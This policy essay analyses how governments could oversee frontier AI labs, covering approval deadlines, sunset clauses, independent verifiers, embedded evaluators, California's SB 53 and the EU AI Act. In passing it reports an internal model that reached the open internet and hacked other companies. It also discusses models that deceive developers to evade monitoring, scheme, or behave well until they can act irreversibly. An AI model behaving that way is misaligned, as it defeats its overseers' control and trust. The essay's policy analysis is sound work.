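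Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the institute's analysis, objects that a dangerous model could be released just because the agency was busy. Khan accepts that there are legitimate reasons not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But if a model caused a catastrophe, neither published test results nor a later lawsuit would undo it. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

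OpenAI's deadline applies only to public release. For highly capable models in internal use, OpenAI proposed periodic assessments by private organizations that CAISI would certify, so a lab wouldn't have to wait for an answer before using a model.

The opposite rule is to treat silence as refusal, as the MONITOR Act in effect would. This prevents untested models from getting through, but it also lets officials stop a model just by not answering.

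Suppose, using invented figures, that labs submit six models a month and the agency can test four. If a missed deadline counts as approval, two models a month go ahead untested. If it counts as refusal, the queue grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year, which is six months' work for the agency.

A government could exploit either rule by cutting the agency's budget. If a missed deadline counts as approval, fewer staff means more models go through untested, which might suit an administration friendly to the labs. If it counts as refusal, the queue gets longer and labs have more reason to do officials a favour in return for a quick answer.

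Khan's extension would help with a temporary rush but not with a permanent backlog, and it would need a firm limit. Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government, and they can normally complete the deal if officials do nothing for 30 days. But officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which large companies often need months to produce. Without a firm limit, an AI agency with the same option could turn a 10-day deadline into a 100-day one.

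Labs could also abuse a deadline, for example by submitting ten versions of a model at once so that the agency can't finish testing them all. A reasonable compromise might be to treat the agency's silence as approval in most cases, but allow one fixed extension for a model that has already failed a published test for a specific danger. After the extension, the agency would have to refuse in writing or let the lab proceed.

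### Do sunset clauses end powers?

FRONTIER's emergency power would be permanent. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists nine sections, and none is a sunset clause. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July text has no end date for that override either.

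The record of earlier sunset clauses is mixed, and it depends a lot on who has to agree to the renewal:

| Power | Who renews it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National emergencies | The president, every year | Presidents have declared 91 since 1976, and were still renewing one from 1979 in late 2025 |
| Orders to run the Campbell plant | The energy secretary, every 90 days | Seven orders in a row |
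| Temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 | Congress | Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Surveillance of foreigners abroad under section 702 | Congress | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Congress | More than 50 renewals, with lapses in the early 1990s |
| Independent counsel law of 1978 | Congress | Three renewals, then expiry in 1999 |

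US national emergencies are the clearest warning that an expiry date may not keep a power temporary. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 such emergencies. President Carter declared one in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, and every president since has renewed it, although the hostages came home in January 1981 (Little, 2025). The latest notice renewing a separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, states that Iran's actions "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat" (Federal Register, 2026). That may well be true, but a president can make the same claim every year without having to persuade anyone.

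Presidents do end some emergencies when the reason for them has gone. The emergencies over Nicaragua and South Africa, both declared in 1985, lasted about five and six years, but the annual deadline had little to do with their ending. One emergency, over Russian uranium, did expire in 2013 because nobody renewed it, but a year earlier the president had declared a replacement that protected the same property.

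The 1976 Act requires each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency. Neither chamber voted on whether to end one until 2019, when Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency at the Mexican border and President Trump vetoed it. A bill in Congress would initially limit new declarations to 20 days on which Congress is in session.

A power can also outlive the law that created it. The old law behind American export controls had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse several times. Presidents declared emergencies to keep the controls going without it. The Brennan Center lists six of these, from 1983 to 2001, with the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The last one kept the system running for most of the next 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The Commerce Department used that permanent law against Fable 5. If Congress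 put a sunset clause on an AI approval power but left broad emergency powers in place, a president might try to use them to keep the approval power going after it expired.

Votes in Congress sometimes do change or end a power. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under the Patriot Act. Two years later, part of the act was about to expire, which forced Congress to decide. It ended the bulk collection but renewed the underlying power. The independent counsel law allowed special prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Congress let it expire after these investigations had damaged both Republican and Democratic administrations.

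In both cases, lawmakers had learned something about how the government was using the power, or had seen it used against their own side. They might learn very little about orders that stop secret models, which is a strong reason to require the Secretary to publish those orders.

Those cases are famous and might not be typical. American states provide a broader test, because about three dozen passed laws from 1976 onwards that would close state agencies automatically unless the legislature renewed them. Several states later dropped these laws because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Texas kept its system, in which a permanent staff examines each agency before the vote, and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies. This suggests that a sunset clause works better when someone has the time and access to find out whether the power is still useful. Reviewers of an AI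 agency would need to be able to read its secret files.

### When a safeguard lapses

Sunset clauses can also end a power that people still need. From 2007, federal inspectors checked security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme lapsed, and the inspectors lost their authority.

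The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 1990, less than three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The government used the old military draft law to get priority for its supplies instead, so the lapse did little to constrain it and did limited harm to the war effort.

A lapse in an AI law could be more dangerous than either, because labs would know the date in advance. A lab planning a risky training run might wait a few weeks for the law to expire. It would also have a strong reason to lobby against renewal, and would need to persuade only a few senators to delay it.

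Congress could require both chambers to vote on renewal by a fixed date, without amendments and after an outside review of every order, so that a few opponents couldn't make the law expire by keeping renewal off the agenda. This would prevent a lapse like the one in chemical security. It wouldn't ensure much scrutiny, though, because senators risk very little by voting for renewal but will get the blame for the next disaster if they vote against it. Congress also tends to extend laws inside large spending bills, as it did with the Defense Production Act in September 2026, and few members will reject a whole budget over one clause.

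Allowing amendments would make the renewal vote more useful, but lawmakers might then expand the power. An incident can prompt proposals to expand a bill even before it becomes law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules on containing models because of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The addition may be sensible, but a renewal vote soon after an accident would probably favour more government power, regardless of how well the existing law had worked.

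Another answer is automatic tightening, in which the conditions for using the power become stricter over time instead of the power ending suddenly. For example, the Secretary could issue the provisional order and the first final order alone, but need a judge's consent for the first renewal and a vote in Congress for the third. On FRONTIER's timetable, the Secretary could then hold a model for at most 135 days without a judge's consent and 315 days without a vote in Congress. The Secretary could still act at once in a real emergency, but would need agreement from more and more people to keep holding a model for years.

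This has drawbacks too. If Congress was deadlocked on day 315, the restrictions on a dangerous model would lapse, so the original objection still applies, though with less force. And 135 days is more than twice the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so the stricter conditions would often take effect after the model had lost most of its value. The Secretary's early orders would have to be shorter for those conditions to protect a lab's lead.

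Congress could apply the same idea to the whole statute. If lawmakers didn't renew it, officials would lose the power to judge individual models, and every frontier lab would instead face a fixed waiting period, much like the hash-and-wait proposal. Labs would have less reason to hope for a lapse, and officials couldn't use the remaining rule against one company. But a fixed wait could only delay a dangerous model, so Congress would probably want to keep the power to issue short emergency orders that a judge must confirm.

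## Who should hold the power, and is a veto needed?

Deadlines and judges can restrain an official who has the power to stop a lab, but lawmakers still have to decide which official gets that power. In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an obvious candidate because its staff already test frontier models and know the people who build them. By late 2026, however, the centre was small, had no permanent head and was becoming more closely tied to the White House.

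### The testing centre in late 2026

CAISI was already weak when its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, a request the Associated Press revealed in November in the story ABC News carried. The centre had lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Any lab that the July FRONTIER text counts as "very large" spends more than 300 times CAISI's budget on AI development.

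A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more detailed account from The Information. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so the people who measure a model's dangers would work for the people who negotiate with labs about releasing it.

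Some people think the move could help, because a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. A direct line would let testers warn the president about a model, but putting them in the chain of command is different, because testers whose boss is bargaining with the lab have a reason to find what the boss needs. Nobody has shown that CAISI's testers have done this, though it would be hard to tell while the centre publishes nothing.

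### What the Supreme Court left of independence

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect a regulator from the president by creating a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. It held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who can therefore remove them at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling covers agencies that carry out a law against private parties. That would almost certainly include an agency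 that ordered a lab to stop using a model.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it let Lisa Cook stay on the Fed's board while she fought her removal. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the majority traced the Fed's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were set apart from presidential control to keep politics out of monetary policy. An AI commission has no comparable predecessor. Its supporters could argue that political control of superintelligence would be worse than political control of interest rates, but that argument might not help because the exception depends on history.

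The FRONTIER Act gives the routine powers to the Under Secretary for AI Security, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It doesn't try to create an independent body. *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly fire an official whom a department head appoints, but this hardly matters in practice, since the president could tell the Secretary to fire the official.

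Congress still has weaker tools. It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders. It can also make general rules about how agencies act, a power the Supreme Court has never questioned, according to the Congressional Research Service. For example, Congress could order CAISI to publish a summary of its tests every quarter. A president could fire a director who obeyed, but people would notice when the next summary didn't appear.

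The law can also require more than a bare majority for a commission to act. Suppose a commission has five seats, the president's party holds three, and the law requires four votes to stop a lab. At least one member from the other party has to agree. If the president fires the two opposition members, only three votes remain and the commission can't stop any lab. The law would have to base the threshold on all five seats, though, including vacant ones. If it required four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could stop a lab on their own.

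The same supermajority rule is dangerous if labs need the commission's approval to proceed. If a president fired two members, the commission couldn't approve anything, and every lab would have to wait. So the rule protects labs only if the commission needs a supermajority to stop work, and even then it slows the commission's response to an emergency.

In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch wrote that Congress may have given commissions so much power only because it expected them to be independent, and that a president would probably veto a bill that took the power back. Congress would find it just as hard to take power back from an AI agency. This is a good argument for a sunset clause, because the president can't veto the expiry of a law.

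### Six places to put the power

Legal protection from removal is now mostly unavailable, so much depends on dividing the work among people who don't share a boss. The main options differ in who tests a model, who decides what happens to it and who can reverse that decision:

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce official | Government staff or licensed verifiers | The Secretary | The president and the courts |
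| Commission | The commission's staff | Its members, by vote | The courts, or the president by replacing members |
| Licensed verifiers | Private organizations | Verifiers judge safety; an official imposes penalties | The agency that licenses them |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff based inside the lab | The agency that sent them | That agency's head and the courts |
| Joint consent | Either body or both | Two bodies, which must agree | The courts |
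| Congressional override | An agency | The agency, which must notify Congress | Congress, by passing a law |

If the Secretary of Commerce makes the decision, voters know whom to blame. That gives some protection against regulatory capture, because a lab that has won over the technical staff still has to convince a politician who will be held responsible for a disaster. But this arrangement is also the most open to state control, because the Secretary answers to a president who may want something from the lab, and because the Secretary also runs the export controls that the department used in June.

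A commission with a supermajority rule is better at resisting a president who wants to punish one company, but it's more exposed to influence from the companies themselves. Few people understand frontier models without having worked on them, so many commissioners would come from the labs or hope to work there next. If a decision to stop a lab needs four votes out of five, the lab can block it by persuading two members.

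### Verifiers and the people who pay them

An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses to assess a lab's safety practices. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Dean Ball has argued for a version of it, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified labs from some lawsuits failed in 2026.

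*Slaughter* makes private verifiers more attractive, because a president can't fire them. Under the July FRONTIER text, a verifier could examine a very large lab's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who would decide whether to issue an order. An official who wanted to invent a danger might have to explain why the lab's own verifier had found none. But the Under Secretary would license the verifiers, and a verifier afraid of losing its licence might report what the administration wanted.

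Verifiers are more obviously vulnerable to pressure from the labs. LawAI objects that in the leading proposals, a lab chooses and pays its own verifier. A strict verifier may lose its customer to a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to depend on a few AI companies for their income. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a verifier that loses one as a customer can't easily replace it.

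There is good experimental evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. At a randomly chosen half of the factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would work less well for AI, because judging whether a model is scheming is far harder than measuring smoke, but random assignment and a central fund would be just as easy to copy.

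The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes something close to this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Labs would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs. Verifiers would rotate, and the law would cap how much of a verifier's income could come from any one lab. The government would do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. Later, each lab would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their results would trigger a review. This would make it harder for a lab to buy a good result, but it would also give the regulator control over every verifier's income. The rules for the fund and the assignments would have to be mechanical, or the scheme would replace capture by the labs with capture by the regulator.

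The labs' own proposals leave them more control. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI for wanting each developer to hire its own auditor without government licensing. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes developers engaging outside assessors at the times and depths likely to be most informative. That's reasonable for research, but in oversight it lets a lab avoid being tested when its model looks worst. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead recommends giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information.

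LawAI would replace the hired referee with compulsory liability insurance. Insurers have a financial reason to assess a lab's risk carefully, because they have to pay later if they underestimate it. This should work well for accidents that insurers can afford to cover. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. And if no company would insure a new model, the lab would face a private veto, with fewer rights of appeal than against an agency.

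### Evaluators inside the lab

Both IFP and ARI want government staff to work closely with labs. IFP would base CAISI employees in the companies so the government knows about major research projects and internal deployments. ARI would create a standing team for each developer, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks. Amodei has asked for something similar. Of the six arrangements, this one best prevents a lab from hiding things, because an evaluator in the building can notice that a model has gone into daily use before anyone reports it.

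The evaluators may come to see the lab's habits as normal, though, particularly if they hope to work there. Rotating them helps, and ARI would require it, along with limits on moving between examiner and lab jobs. Evaluators may also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open warnings about how it was run. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to deal with them in time.

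Embedded staff could also become a means of state control. IFP wants CAISI to advise on export controls for frontier AI, and to make contracts with labs that could include subsidized computing power for safety teams. Each idea has a sensible purpose, but together they would mean that the agency with staff inside the lab also advises on the kind of order that shut down Fable 5, and could also fund part of the lab's research. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to tell those staff about a worrying test result. The law could help by keeping evaluators out of contract and export decisions, and by restricting what they may tell officials involved in them.

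### Requiring two bodies to agree

Requiring two bodies to agree can protect labs if both must agree to stop a model, but it can make things worse for labs if both must agree to let one proceed. Suppose, with invented figures, that each body independently has a 10% chance of going along with an abusive attempt to stop a lab and recognizes 90% of truly dangerous models. If both must agree before the government can stop a model, the chance of abuse falls to 1%, but they stop only 81% of dangerous models. If the lab instead needs permission from both, they stop 99% of dangerous models, but the chance of an abusive hold rises to 19% because either body can cause one. Labs would also have to satisfy two sets of officials.

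These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. The Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence serve the same president, so if one joined in an abuse, the other probably would too. After *Slaughter*, the same is true of most pairs of federal agencies. The second body would therefore have to be outside the executive branch, and for an urgent decision that normally means a judge.

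Congress is the other possibility. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would receive each emergency order and a report twice a year. This would make abuse harder to hide, but wouldn't stop it. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and it still hadn't resumed by November. Congress also can't cancel an order just by voting to. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule an executive decision. Congress would have to pass a new law, and if the president vetoed it, freeing one lab would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Labs can also lobby Congress, and a majority from the president's party may not want to investigate. It's more realistic for Congress to review how officials have used the power and decide whether they should keep it.

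### What California learns about internal use

All six arrangements assume that somebody has a veto. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, is the main American attempt to oversee internal work without one. It puts the main duties on developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

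Labs must send confidential summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. Mythos Preview had been in internal use for only six weeks when Anthropic announced it, so a lab could adopt a model, learn what it needed and start on the next one between two summaries. Late amendments to the bill removed a requirement for labs to publish their internal risk assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with the heavier duties.

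Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. That was probably the most important internal incident of 2026. The July FRONTIER text would do better because it counts a loss of control even if no one is injured.

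ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law also has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reports that legislators added a requirement to hire third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement, while Illinois kept one. The accord that asks labs to hire auditors is voluntary, so it only partly replaces a legal requirement.

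A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see the law as a way to produce evidence, in which labs design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They call it a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But they find that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, a way to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and an answer to recursive self-improvement. These are large gaps if disclosure alone is meant to control internal risk.

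The careers of the report's contributors are a small piece of evidence that independent assessors are hard to find. One author now works at Anthropic, and another at the California office that receives the labs' summaries. Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. None of this suggests that their work was biased, but few people can do this job, and they will often have worked for, or will soon work for, someone they assess.

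### Disclosing how far research is automated

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI put forward a plan in October 2026 to make labs disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group's August blueprint shows how this could work. Labs would follow a schedule borrowed from the rules for publicly traded companies, reporting on the automation of their research every quarter and on any material change within four business days of discovering it.

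The blueprint favors figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the models' output that a person has reviewed. A lab would also have to report whether its human supervisors can really intervene, have enough time and information to judge the work, and keep control of decisions. This is much more specific than SB 53. If the share of reviewed output fell from 60% to 5% in a quarter, the government would know that people were losing track of the research, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

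Most of these filings would be confidential, whereas IFP generally prefers publication. It would ask labs to share scientific information voluntarily and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents that describe how models should behave. It would also raise CAISI's budget to at least $84 million, roughly what Britain's institute already gets. IFP chose these policies partly to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

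Publication is better protection against that misuse than confidential filing. If only officials know that a lab has a powerful internal model, they can quietly ask for access to it or threaten the lab with an export-control letter. A disclosure law would then remove one of the few protections labs now have, the government's ignorance of their internal work. ARI promises that no lab would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but this wouldn't bind an official who used a different law. Details that would help competitors or thieves have to stay secret, but a lab could publish that it has started using a much more capable model, and what share of its research people still check, without helping them much.

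### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has more power than California but doesn't require approval. Its AI Act puts four duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which CSIS lists as evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and officials can extend them to smaller models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, order the company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

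It is unclear how much of this covers work inside a lab, partly because of the exemption for purely scientific research that Pistillo noted. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble adds that a company's own model doesn't count as being on the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that a model that only runs experiments fits these exclusions. But one could also argue that a model that writes the code for a commercial successor is essential to a product and that its purpose isn't solely scientific. The second reading seems closer to what the labs do, but nobody can rely on it until a court or the Commission settles the question.

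Even on the broader reading, if the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, the lab could take it off the European market and keep using it internally in California.

Incident reporting has a similar problem. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, so an attack that causes no physical damage can fall outside it. The Commission tries to fix this in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice that many developers follow sets a five-day deadline for reporting these breaches, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

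### Is an emergency stop enough?

Disclosure can prevent some harm by itself. A lab that has to describe its safeguards may find that it doesn't have any, and SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public about them. Employees can compare the lab's written promises with what they see at work. Legislators, insurers and customers can react to what they learn. These effects take time, and they work best on companies that care about their reputation. Disclosure can't stop a lab that truthfully reports a serious danger and carries on, or a model that is already copying itself to other computers.

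ARI would therefore add an emergency power that covers development and internal use as well as release. Only senior officials in named posts could use it. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse after a fixed period if there was no ruling. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

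This removes most of the leverage that comes from delay. In the earlier invented example, where a hold costs a lab $20 million a day, a 72-hour order would cost $60 million, while FRONTIER's 45-day provisional order could cost $900 million. If a judge took as long as Judge Lin did in March, the hold would last about 20 days and cost $400 million. That's still a serious threat, but the official would have to defend the hold in court within days. The law would also have to forbid a second order on the same facts, or officials could issue a new one every three days.

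But the blueprint would also allow stops outside emergencies. It would put the conditions for stopping work into each lab's safety framework, and it recommends halting further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate has ended. Read literally, this would let a federal examiner stop a lab by disagreeing with it, without the 72-hour limit, so the lab would in effect need the examiner's approval to continue. Congress could avoid this by letting work continue during a dispute unless a judge ordered otherwise.

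An emergency power also depends on somebody noticing the emergency. OpenAI found the shared message board in its training only after the attack on Hugging Face, and a government that relied on the company's reports would have found out even later. So the power makes sense only alongside evaluators inside the labs and prompt disclosure. IFP describes a worrying scenario in which fully automated research produces jumps in ability every week or even every day. A report due after four business days could then arrive after the lab had moved on to another model.

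This combination looks workable for accidents like those of 2026, which did limited damage. Officials with good information could have stopped the work before a similar but more capable model did more harm. The combination would also give officials much less to bargain with than a system in which every new model needs their consent, because a lab could carry on unless the government was ready to go to court.

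It works poorly against a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible. Before then, the government would have no incident to point to and probably couldn't show a judge that harm was imminent. People who consider this the main danger have a good reason to want a check before internal use begins. A fixed waiting period for every lab would provide one, and because it would end without anyone's permission, officials couldn't demand favors in return for approval. But if tests during the wait found only weak signs of scheming, someone would still have to decide whether those were enough to act on, and both the lab and the government would have incentives to decide wrongly.
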